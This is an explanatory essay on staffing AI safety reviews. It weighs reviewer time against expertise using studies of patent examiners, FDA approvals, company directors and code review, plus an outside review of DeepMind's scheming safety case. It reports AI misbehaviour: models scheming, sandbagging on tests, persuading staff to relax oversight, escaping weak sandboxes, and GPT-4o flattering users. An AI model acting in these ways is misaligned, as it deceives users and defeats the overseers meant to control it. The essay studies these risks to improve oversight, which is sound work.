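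Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models and moving the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical employees to safety, security and alignment work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January. That condition could matter more than the six weeks, because it allows more time if the safety work is unfinished.

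Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones. Its stated purpose is to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention, and the news reports don't mention giving reviewers time to read. A minimum wait is useful because nobody can shorten it to meet a deadline, but it protects a review only if someone is free to do it during those two weeks.

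These delays matter more when models improve faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a month-old test result is roughly as out of date as a two-month-old result used to be.

### When each case gets fewer hours

Research on AI reviewers can't yet show how much difference an hour less of review time makes, but there is research on this for patent examiners. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) shows what happened when the US patent office gave the same examiners less time. An examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications for anything similar, and either grants the patent or explains why not, which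 takes 19 hours on average.

The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as they become more senior, cutting the allowance by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion. For an application about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours, while one at GS-14 gets 23.4, about half as much.

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million patent applications handled by about 9,000 examiners and followed examiners through their promotions. They compared each examiner with his or her own earlier record, so they could rule out that lenient examiners get promoted more often. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners should not be getting better inventions.

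Examiners granted more patents as their hours fell. An examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or about 10 points higher after the researchers adjusted for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%, so even 10 points is a large change. Examiners with less time also did less of their own searching and were less likely to reject an invention as obvious. Obviousness rejections are especially slow because the examiner may have to combine several earlier sources to justify one.

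The extra grants may have been correct if junior examiners had been too strict. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. US patents from examiners with less time were less likely to be granted there, which suggests that at least some of the extra grants were mistakes.

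Fewer hours are the most likely explanation for much of the rise in grant rates after promotion. Examiners promoted to the top grades also gain the right to sign off their own work, which might make them more lenient, but grant rates also rose after lower-level promotions, where supervision stayed the same. The step from GS-7 to GS-9 alone added 3.8 points. In a later proposal published by The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, the two researchers recommended giving examiners more time, particularly at the higher grades.

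How far this applies to AI depends on what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant one. Examiners who are short of time are therefore more likely to err by approving. The same could happen at OpenAI. At Anthropic, an unfinished review could delay the release, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the release to avoid causing a delay.

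Patent examiners also handle a steady stream of mostly unrelated inventions against a quota, while AI reviewers handle a few large cases in which each model builds on the last. An AI reviewer who has reviewed the earlier models might save hours that a patent examiner could not, so there is little reason to expect the same 10 to 19 point effect in AI review. But examiners saved time by dropping slow checks first, and AI reviewers seem likely to do the same, because a reviewer who skips a slow check can still hand in a finished review.

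### When the date is fixed

A deadline can affect a review even when the total time looks generous. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied this in 2008 using approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Under agreements dating from 1992, drug companies pay the FDA fees and it aims to decide quickly. At the time of the study, it promised to decide on 90% of new applications within 10 months.

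The researchers compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later had a severe safety problem, meaning the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. In their first results, from March 2008, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

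The FDA disputed the data. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, rejected the idea that deadlines affected safety and said the agency would not approve a drug if it wasn't ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but replied that the FDA's records had omitted many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near deadlines and 5% of 226 others.

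The difference remained after the correction, but the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a handful of missing warnings can change the result noticeably. Differences between the drugs themselves could also explain the pattern. A drug with worrying evidence takes longer to assess, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it might have caused trouble later even if reviewers had had another three months. Patent supervisors assign cases largely at random, but nobody assigns drugs to early or late approval that way, so this study is weaker evidence that time pressure causes mistakes.

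The study is still useful for thinking about launch dates. Psychiatric Times reports that the researchers advised relying more on staffing and less on deadlines, which they believed would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. In the invented example, this would mean paying for the missing 3.7 hours a week instead of shortening every review to meet the launch date. An AI company could not easily repeat the study on itself, because it releases too few models to compare rushed approvals with unhurried ones.

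Patent examiners and FDA drug reviewers assess applications as their main job. Dedicated reviewers have fewer competing demands, but their employers can still give them too many cases or too little time for each.

### When another job needs attention

Company directors are closer to part-time AI reviewers. An independent director attends board meetings, sits on committees and monitors managers, usually alongside other work. It is hard to tell whether being busy makes directors worse at this, because the most capable people receive the most invitations to join boards, and their ability can hide the effect of their workload.

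*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) separated the effect of workload from that of ability by studying what happened when a director or chief executive died. Suppose a woman sits on the boards of firms A and B, and a colleague on one of her committees at firm A dies. She has to take over some of his work, which leaves her less time for firm B. Her ability hasn't changed, and nothing has happened at firm B, so if investors mark down firm B's shares, her extra workload is a plausible reason. For comparison, the paper used firms linked to A through directors who had not shared a committee with the person who died and so had less reason to take on extra work.

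The study covered 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 linked firms. After sudden deaths, shares in firms with a newly overloaded director fell by 1.55% on average, while shares in the comparison firms did not change significantly. The falls were larger when the overloaded director was already busy, and when they had shared an audit committee with the person who died, since audit work is probably the most demanding committee work.

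Share prices only reflect what investors expected, so the researchers also looked at the affected firms' later records. They found lower-quality earnings reports and signs that chief executives were extracting more pay, both consistent with weaker monitoring. Share prices also fell further where the distracted director had more industry experience, which suggests that distraction harms a firm more when the director is better placed to notice a problem. An AI company that relies on one exceptionally knowledgeable part-time reviewer could be exposed in the same way.

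A director's main job can have a similar effect. Stein and Zhao studied executives who also sat on other companies' boards, expecting them to put their own employer first when it was in difficulty. Their data, described in W. P. Carey School of Business' *When asking a busy person can backfire*, covered 8,169 executives between 1996 and 2016. Executives were more likely to miss meetings of the other board when their employer was among the worst-performing fifth on the stock market. Firms with a distracted executive on the board had a market value about 6% lower than similar firms without one. Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, also found that attendance fell when directors had to deal with trouble at other firms in unrelated industries.

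An AI reviewer whose main job is going badly can still attend the meeting and agree with the recommendation after reading only the summary, which is harder to detect than a missed meeting. The director studies measure how distraction affects a firm's value, so they can't show how many dangerous models a distracted reviewer would miss. They do show that a reviewer's usual workload is the wrong thing to measure, since an executive may have three hours a week for oversight in an ordinary month and none in a bad one.

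Reviewers inside an AI company may be busiest when their judgement matters most. When an AI model escapes its restrictions, the company's research and safety leaders have to manage the response, and they also have new evidence from the incident to review before the next release. The directors' outside troubles, by contrast, were mostly unrelated to the board they neglected.

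## What reviewers have to know

A reviewer with a whole quiet month for a safety case can still miss its main flaw, if noticing the flaw takes knowledge the reviewer doesn't have. Judging a frontier model draws on at least four kinds of expertise:

- the harm domain, such as biology or cybersecurity: how people cause the harm and what usually stops them;
- how developers train and test models: what a test score reveals about a model, and what can distort it;
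- the particular system and company: which tools and permissions the model will have, who will use it and what staff do in practice;
- the assessment of safety arguments: whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether the evidence supports each premise.

Few people have all four kinds of knowledge, so a company usually needs several reviewers to cover them. An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how much each kind contributes, because the reviewers published each of their doubts separately.

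### Six reviewers and one safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing aims of its own. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was not capable enough to cause severe harm this way, even if its aims were bad. It did not try to prove that the model's aims were good, which would be harder.

DeepMind first claims that a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) to cause severe harm. DeepMind then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

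Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. Six part-time reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. Together they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from what the company had published.

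Each reviewer first read the case alone so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then divided the detailed work and looked for "defeaters", meaning doubts that could overturn a step in the argument.

### Flaws that take different knowledge to notice

DeepMind's case assumes that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concludes that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Reviewers who have never worked on large software systems could miss the flaw in this argument, which Barrett and colleagues showed with two software failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and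 it lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary controls on an important system without any stealth.

These examples weaken DeepMind's assumption but don't refute it. Knight Capital's loss is less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe harm. Both failures were accidents, and a model trying to cause one would still have to get its change past colleagues who might ask what it was for. But a harmful change that looked like an honest mistake might get past them as easily as a real mistake.

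The reviewers had gaps in their knowledge of harm domains. The team's listed expertise includes neither biology nor cybersecurity, yet they had to rate how plausible it was that a model would help produce a bioweapon. They rated this the least plausible of six routes to severe harm. A biologist might well have agreed with that rating, but might also have known of a reason to disagree.

A company can hire specialists to fill such gaps. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can consult outside specialists, who need not be AI experts, so the company can choose from many more biologists. But a virologist who has never tested a model may assume that a low score on a biology test reflects the model's true ability.

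A professional model tester would ask what produced the low score. The model may be unable to do the task, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging and had mainly tested the model by itself, whereas in real use it would have memory, tools and software that feeds it documents. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running may be given that information in its instructions. The reviewers concluded that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on the tests of situational awareness.

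Knowledge of the particular system and company is the hardest kind for outsiders to get. Suppose a safety case relies on an engineer confirming every action a coding agent takes. An outside expert might find this sensible, while someone who works with the agent every day might know that engineers switch off the confirmation prompts because they are slow. Barrett and colleagues list this as a possible failure, but as outsiders they could not find out whether it happens at DeepMind. Embedded evaluators have a better chance because they work alongside the staff.

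The last flaw is in the argument's logic. DeepMind assumes that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, so it needs to show only that the model lacks one of them. Someone used to assessing safety arguments would ask what happens if that assumption is wrong. A stealthy model with no awareness could learn what it needed from its instructions, and a model with awareness but little stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

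They also compared the wording of the main claim with the argument supporting it. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming, which is only one way a misaligned model could do damage. A reader could accept every test result in the case and still object that the conclusion is too broad.

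The list of defeaters is long, but DeepMind had already noted many of them, including that a model might act too fast for human overseers and that the company had few human scores to compare with the model's. The outside team's new points came largely from checking the logic and considering the tools and permissions around the model. DeepMind had judged that its case would hold for the near future despite the doubts it listed, but the reviewers objected that it had not explained why the remaining risks were acceptable.

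### What the reviewers had to reconstruct

Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four person-months supplying what the published case left out. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in another paper it had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore drew on a New York law and British government guidance to define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

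The reviewers also had to work out what system the case was about. They modelled it as eleven components, including the people who assign tasks, the memory, the access controls and the monitors. DeepMind's tests covered one of these, the language model. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services used by billions of people. The answer affects how much damage a failure could do, and so how strong the evidence should be.

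DeepMind had described three sabotage threats, but only informally. The reviewers developed their own account of how harm could come about and found routes that needed neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a researcher tests an agent in a badly isolated environment and gives it too many permissions, so it reaches real systems. The reviewers concluded that the case needed very strong evidence because they judged that the possible harm was severe, that many people could be exposed to it and that staff might struggle to bring it under control.

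DeepMind's staff could probably have answered some of these questions in an afternoon. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further. A lack of inside knowledge therefore also reduces reviewers' availability, because they spend hours reconstructing missing information when they could be checking the case. Still, the reviewers found that doing their own analysis first helped them understand the system and kept them from simply adopting the developer's view of it.

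The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged it by the standards of a release decision, which may be too harsh for a research paper. DeepMind may also have definitions and risk analyses that it did not publish. The review is therefore better evidence of what an outsider needs in order to judge a model than of how carefully DeepMind made its decision.

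### Auditors and evaluators

Large accounting firms have experience checking other companies' work, and an AI company could hire one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers who could carry out a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety policy.

The paper compares six kinds of firm. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte, and the evaluation firms include METR and Apollo Research. The table gives the ratings by Homewood and colleagues.

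| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviewing | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
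| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates high on both AI expertise and compliance reviewing, so Homewood and colleagues propose combining different kinds. The cheapest option would be to hire a Big Four firm alone. A more ambitious company could add an evaluation firm as a subcontractor, and the most thorough option would add several specialists, for example in cybersecurity.

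A sample checklist in the paper shows why the pairing could help. The checklist is meant to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, and its five yes-or-no items include naming two staff members to monitor the case and reviewing the threats every quarter. An accountant can confirm that two people have the job and that the quarterly reviews took place. But the company could pass all five items while the safety case was out of date, and only someone who understood the model could notice.

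Sharing the work has drawbacks too. Contracts become more complicated, staff may not know which firm to talk to, and each firm can blame the other for a missed problem. An accountant may also assume that the evaluation firm has checked a technical claim when nobody has.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, because nobody has measured how well these firms review AI companies. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with METR, which evaluates AI models, so the paper's assessment of evaluation firms is not entirely disinterested. Still, the low rating for accountants' AI knowledge is plausible, because the Big Four's AI teams don't usually work on frontier models.

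### Whether expertise improves detection

Barrett and colleagues report that the reviewers with more experience in AI, evaluations and safety assurance identified more of the problems on first reading. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers six people, includes no figures and is the team's assessment of itself.

Software projects offer much larger samples. Another developer usually reads a change before it goes into a program, and later bug fixes show what that reviewer missed. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) studied 28,127 reviews from 2013 at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. For each bug fix, they traced the corrected lines back to the change that had last altered them and looked up who had approved it. By this measure, 54% of the reviews had missed a bug.

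Reviewers who had completed more reviews missed slightly fewer bugs. If the coefficients are based on natural logarithms, as is usual, a reviewer with ten times as many past reviews was about 3 percentage points less likely to miss a bug, or about 9 points for the Android version of Firefox. A queue of waiting reviews ten times as long raised the chance of a miss by about 4 points, while a code change ten times as large raised it by about 23. All the factors together explained only 12 to 17% of the variation in whether a review missed a bug.

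These modest figures need care because Kononenko and colleagues counted completed reviews, which are a rough stand-in for knowledge. Experienced reviewers may also receive harder changes, which would make them look worse than they are. This might explain why, in Firefox for Android, reviewers with more experience of that part of the software missed slightly more bugs.

Mozilla's "super reviews" had a larger effect. Changes to the core of the software need an extra review by one of about 30 highly experienced developers, and bugs were about 14 percentage points less likely to get through with this review. The extra reviewer adds attention as well as expertise, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

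*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) also found a significant link between reviewers' expertise and software quality in three open-source projects. *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the original data for one of the projects, a programming toolkit called Qt. The typical reviewer's expertise was significantly related to defects after only one of the two Qt releases.

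Krutauz and colleagues then removed every measure of reviewing, including the expertise measures, from their models. For the two Qt releases, the share of the variation in defects that the models explained fell from 62% to 61% and from 66% to 64%. For six releases of Google's Chrome browser, it fell by at most two percentage points. A component's past defects and the number of people who had worked on it predicted its future defects much better than the reviewing measures did.

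One measure, the number of changes to a component that none of its main authors had written or approved, did somewhat better. It reflects a lack of people who know the component well, and it was significantly related to later defects in five of the six Chrome releases, though the strength of the link varied widely. Krutauz and colleagues still found no direct effect of reviewing on defects when they mapped how all the factors influenced one another.

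These studies compare more experienced developers with less experienced ones, but everyone reviewing code at Mozilla can read code. The studies therefore don't show that an AI company could replace its specialists with people from outside the field. The gap between a virologist and an accountant reading a report on pathogens is far greater, and nobody has measured its effect on AI releases. The more relevant finding for AI companies is that experience did little to offset the size of the job. An expert who receives a very long safety report may miss more than a less experienced reviewer with a short one.

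### When testers sense a problem

Expert reviewers can also notice a problem without changing the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI later explained that its review had not stopped the update because automated evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users in trials seemed to like the new version.

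The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tested for it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and user trials outweigh the testers' impressions.

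Both criticisms are fair, but they describe different failures. A reviewer who misses a flaw needs more knowledge, more time or better evidence, while one who notices a flaw but can't get anyone to act on it needs authority, or at least a rule that the launch waits while someone investigates. OpenAI's testers were between the two, because they noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify it. Hiring more perceptive testers might have produced a clearer warning, but the decision-makers would still have had to give it more weight than the favourable numbers.

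The testers' unease looks more decisive in hindsight than it may have seemed at the time. OpenAI has not said how often testers feel that a model is slightly off before a launch that turns out fine. If this happens with most models, delaying every time would be costly and might teach staff to disregard the testers. Sycophancy is outside the three fields that SAG tracks for severe harm, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how SAG would treat a similar warning about a pathogen or a cyberattack.

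Someone experienced in testing models could have helped turn the testers' vague impression into evidence, for example by having the model answer the same question for users who expressed opposite opinions and counting how often its answer changed to match the user's view. If the new version did this much more often than the old one, OpenAI would have had a specific reason to delay the update.

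## Whether availability and expertise really trade off

An AI company would like reviewers who know the subject thoroughly and have plenty of time for the evidence. The argument that it can't have both in the same person has four premises:

1. The expertise that a deployment review needs is scarce.
2. The people who have it are in demand for building models.
3. Full-time reviewing attracts less expert people, or dulls the knowledge of those who do it.
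4. Releases can't wait until busy experts are free.

A company can avoid choosing between available reviewers and expert ones if it can find more experts, free them from other work, employ them as full-time reviewers without their expertise fading, or delay the release until they have time.

### How scarce the experts are

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion article about proposed US government reviews, that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. She adds that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, so academics often depend on companies for the means to study large models. Researchers without access to a frontier model find it hard to become good at testing one.

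Hiring a firm doesn't fully solve the problem. Homewood and colleagues write that AI evaluation firms have the most relevant knowledge but currently have limited capacity. The big accounting firms have far more staff, but their experienced partners may not be available for AI work, and the market may be too small to attract the firms.

The best objection is that only some of the expertise is scarce. Knowledge of how developers train and test frontier models is concentrated in a few companies, but many universities have virologists, and safety engineers work throughout aviation and nuclear power. Hatheway's point concerns outside reviewers, whereas for an internal review the developer already employs the people who are hard to find elsewhere, although they are less independent.

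Organisations can also make expertise scarcer by always using the same experts. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) simulated different rules for choosing reviewers on more than 80,000 past code changes in five large open-source projects. For each change, they replaced one real reviewer with the person the rule chose, then tracked who would have known which files. Choosing whoever had most often reviewed the same files raised the reviewers' expertise by 15%, but it also raised the number of files known to at most one active developer by 60%, because nobody else got the chance to learn about them. An AI company that sends every biology report to the same virologist gets a good review each time, but has nobody to replace her if she leaves.

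### Demand for people who build models

Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, which offers pay that universities can't match. This is good evidence that governments and universities struggle to recruit reviewers, but much weaker evidence that AI companies do, because a company pays builders and reviewers out of the same budget and can offer them the same salary.

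A senior researcher who reviews safety cases still has less time to work on the next model. But the company decides how much that lost time matters. Anthropic, for example, was able to spare technical employees for safety work when it delayed its next training run, though they won't necessarily review releases.

Senior people in some fields review a lot despite the demands on their time. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 120 people in that field, who on average reviewed an estimated 25 to 32 papers a year. Fourteen had reviewed more than 36 conference papers in the previous year, and 12 of those 14 held tenured posts. Respected researchers in the field are expected to review, and a rough guideline is to review three papers for each one submitted, with junior members such as PhD students exempt.

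The survey doesn't measure how good those reviews were, and a conference paper is much shorter than the evidence on a frontier model. Still, it shows that people with better things to do will sometimes review. An AI company could adopt a similar norm, such as expecting everyone who leads a model's development to help review someone else's model.

### Whether full-time reviewers know less

A talented researcher may not want a job reading other people's reports, especially if it pays less or rarely leads to promotion. Someone who does take the job may fall behind in their field. A virologist who leaves the laboratory, for example, will gradually lose track of which techniques have become easy, and a reviewer needs to know that to judge whether a model could help a novice.

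Both worries are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either among AI reviewers. Companies partly control reviewers' pay and prestige. If a company offers reviewers lower salaries than builders and gets weaker applicants, the result is poor evidence about reviewing itself.

Builders' knowledge goes out of date too. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool at Meta that suggested reviewers for changes to the company's software. The tool relied on who had last edited the relevant lines, so it kept suggesting engineers who had moved to other projects, and some engineers complained. A researcher who helped build an AI company's previous model may know little about the current one.

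Reviewing teaches people about the system they review. In the five projects studied by Hajari and colleagues, an average of 80% of files were known to at most one active developer if only people who had written code in a file counted as knowing it. Counting reviewers too lowered the average to 33%. This probably overstates how much reviewing spreads knowledge, since a person can approve a change without learning much from it.

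In the same simulations, the rule that raised expertise most, by 16%, selected people who had contributed heavily and in most months of the past year. Continuity and knowledge of the system therefore went together, but the rule gave more work to people who were already busy. These developers both wrote and reviewed code, so the result doesn't show what happens to someone who only reviews. Still, it makes it likely that a full-time reviewer at an AI company would learn things a visiting specialist wouldn't, such as which tests have been misleading before and which safeguards staff tend to switch off.

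Secondment, in which an employer temporarily lends someone to another team or organisation, could keep a reviewer's knowledge fresh. Homewood and colleagues mention that big accounting firms sometimes lend staff to their clients' internal audit teams. A laboratory could lend a virologist to an AI company for six months, or a company could move one of its own researchers into reviewing and back. But a company researcher who will soon rejoin the team she is reviewing has a reason to go easy on it.

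### Whether releases can wait

AI companies compete to release models first, and a launch date set months ahead may fall in a week when the right expert is busy. OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting its leaders decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Waiting can also be dangerous, for example when an update fixes a security hole in a model that people are already using.

Most launches aren't emergencies of this kind, though. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused its general releases, so both companies can wait when they think the reason is good enough. The wait may also be short, since an expert who can give six hours a week to a 12-hour review would delay the launch by about a week.

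Some reviews are delayed because no specific person is responsible for them. Engineers at Meta could ask a whole team to review a change, and each member might then assume that a colleague would do it. In an experiment with 12,500 engineers, Rigby and colleagues had the software randomly assign one of the three most suitable reviewers whenever an engineer had asked only a team. Changes spent 11.6% less time waiting for review or under review, and the reviewers didn't spend significantly less time reading. Assigning a specific reviewer doesn't give a busy expert more time, but a company that sends its reports to a committee could lose days because nobody is assigned and mistakenly attribute the delay to the experts' schedules.

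### An illustrative model

The premises leave open how much expertise is worth in hours. A simple model helps to answer this, although its numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the evidence on a model contains a flaw, and a reviewer who hasn't yet found it has the same chance of doing so in every hour of work. The chance of finding it within t hours is then

1 − exp(−rt)

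where r is the hourly rate of discovery and exp(−rt) is the chance that the reviewer has still missed the flaw after t hours. A rate of 0.10 means a chance of just under 10% in any one hour.

| Reviewer | Rate (r) | Hours (t) | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.10 | 6 | 45% |
| Generalist | 0.03 | 40 | 70% |
| Both, working independently | – | 46 in total | 83% |

The expert works more than three times as fast as the generalist but has less than a sixth of the time, so the generalist is more likely to find the flaw. Working alone, the expert would need 12 hours to match the generalist's 70% chance of finding it. When both review, the chance that they both miss the flaw is 0.55 × 0.30, or about 17%. An extra hour from the expert then raises the chance that at least one of them finds it by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for an extra hour from the generalist.

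The model also helps judge the worry that an expert's knowledge dulls once she reviews full-time. If she gets 40 hours instead of six, her rate would have to fall from 0.10 to 0.015, a loss of 85%, before she did no better than she used to in six hours.

The result changes if there are some flaws, such as a mistake about virology, that the generalist cannot find however long the review lasts. If half of all flaws are like this, the generalist finds 35% of the total, the expert still finds 45%, and the two together find 64%. The expert finds more flaws than the generalist, despite having less time, once flaws of this kind exceed about 35% of the total.

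Nobody knows the true share for frontier models, and it must vary with the subject. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case can't show it, because the reviewers could list only the flaws they found.

*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) used a different model and reached a result more favourable to expertise. In that model, slightly better reviews gave a conference much more control over which papers it accepted than extra reviews for each paper did. The model doesn't cover the effect of giving the same reviewer more hours, though.

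### What the illustrative model omits

The 83% for both reviewers assumes that one reviewer's chance of missing a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other missed it. But real reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If the expert and the generalist both trust the same misleading test, neither will find the problem. If the expert finds only flaws that the generalist also finds, the pair does no better than 70%.

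Reviewers of the same material often reach different conclusions. *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints* (Kobren, Saha and McCallum, 2019) describes an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference, in which two separate groups of reviewers assessed a tenth of the submissions. The groups disagreed about whether to accept 25.9% of those papers. A second reviewer therefore adds something, though reviewers can disagree about a decision without finding different flaws.

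The fixed rate is also unrealistic. A reviewer usually tries the most promising checks first, so later hours are less likely to turn up the flaw. If the generalist ran out of useful ideas after 20 hours, the remaining 20 would add nothing, and the generalist's chance of finding the flaw would be 45%, the same as the expert's.

Long reports put part-time experts at a disadvantage. If reading the reports takes five hours, as in the earlier example of overload, and reviewers can start looking for flaws only afterward, the expert has one useful hour and a 10% chance of success, while the generalist has 35 hours and a 65% chance. Part-time experts are therefore a poor choice for reading long reports from beginning to end, but a much better one for answering a specific question.

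Finally, the model of review ends when someone finds the flaw, but a reviewer without authority may find it and change nothing, as happened with the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. Reviewers may also look less carefully if their bonuses depend on the launch.

### Assigning reviewers under a cap

Academic conferences have to divide a few experts among thousands of papers, and computer scientists have turned this into an exact mathematical problem. In the standard version, as Kobren and colleagues set it out, each pairing of reviewer i and paper j has a score Aᵢⱼ for how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if reviewer i gets paper j and 0 otherwise. The organisers then choose the assignments to

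maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼAᵢⱼ

under two conditions. No reviewer i may receive more than Uᵢ papers, and every paper j must receive exactly Cⱼ reviews. The cap, Uᵢ, is where availability comes in. A computer can solve this version efficiently.

Kobren and colleagues give an example with four papers and four reviewers, where each paper needs two reviews. Two reviewers are experts who score 0.9 on every paper, and the other two score 0.1. If each expert could review all four papers, the experts would write all eight reviews and the total score would be 7.2. A cap of three papers each lowers the total to 5.6, and a cap of two lowers it to 4.0 because the weaker reviewers have to write half the reviews.

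The organisers can still choose how to spread the loss across papers. With a cap of two, they can put both experts on the same two papers and leave the other two with none, or give every paper one expert. Both plans score 4.0, so the standard method doesn't favour either. Kobren and colleagues therefore require a minimum total score for each paper. This makes an exact solution much harder to compute, so they offer faster methods that come close to it.

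Under the illustrative model, assigning two experts with six hours each to the same release gives a 70% chance of finding a flaw in it and no chance of finding one in the other release. Assigning one expert to each release gives a 45% chance for each and finds more flaws on average. Putting both experts on one release makes sense only if that release is considerably more dangerous than the other.

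Conference organisers have long known that caps have this cost. *A Framework for Optimizing Paper Matching* (2012) warns that limiting reviewers' loads makes some papers more likely to go to very unsuitable people. It suggests replacing the strict limit with a penalty for heavy loads, so that an expert can take an extra paper when the alternative reviewer is unsuitable enough. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) describes how the organisers of the 2021 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence used both, with a strict limit of three papers per reviewer in each phase and a penalty for going above two. Strictly enforcing all their rules would have given some papers much worse reviewers, so they kept the limit and relaxed most of the other rules, including those meant to stop reviewers doing each other favours.

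### What a lighter load costs in practice

Meta measured the effect of moving reviews away from busy people. Its software ranked possible reviewers by suitability, and Rigby and colleagues changed it to divide each person's score by a number that grew with the time they had spent reviewing in the past week. This penalized heavy loads without capping them. The software could only reorder its five best suggestions, so an idle engineer with no relevant experience couldn't reach the list.

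A test on 1.2 million past reviews predicted that the top suggested reviewer's workload would fall by 73%, but that this person would be the one who actually did the review 21 percentage points less often. In a trial with 28,000 engineers, the workload fell by 18% and accuracy by about 5 points. When the top suggestion was someone with free time but the wrong experience, engineers ignored it and chose someone lower on the list. They picked the top suggestion for 20% of changes, down from 30%.

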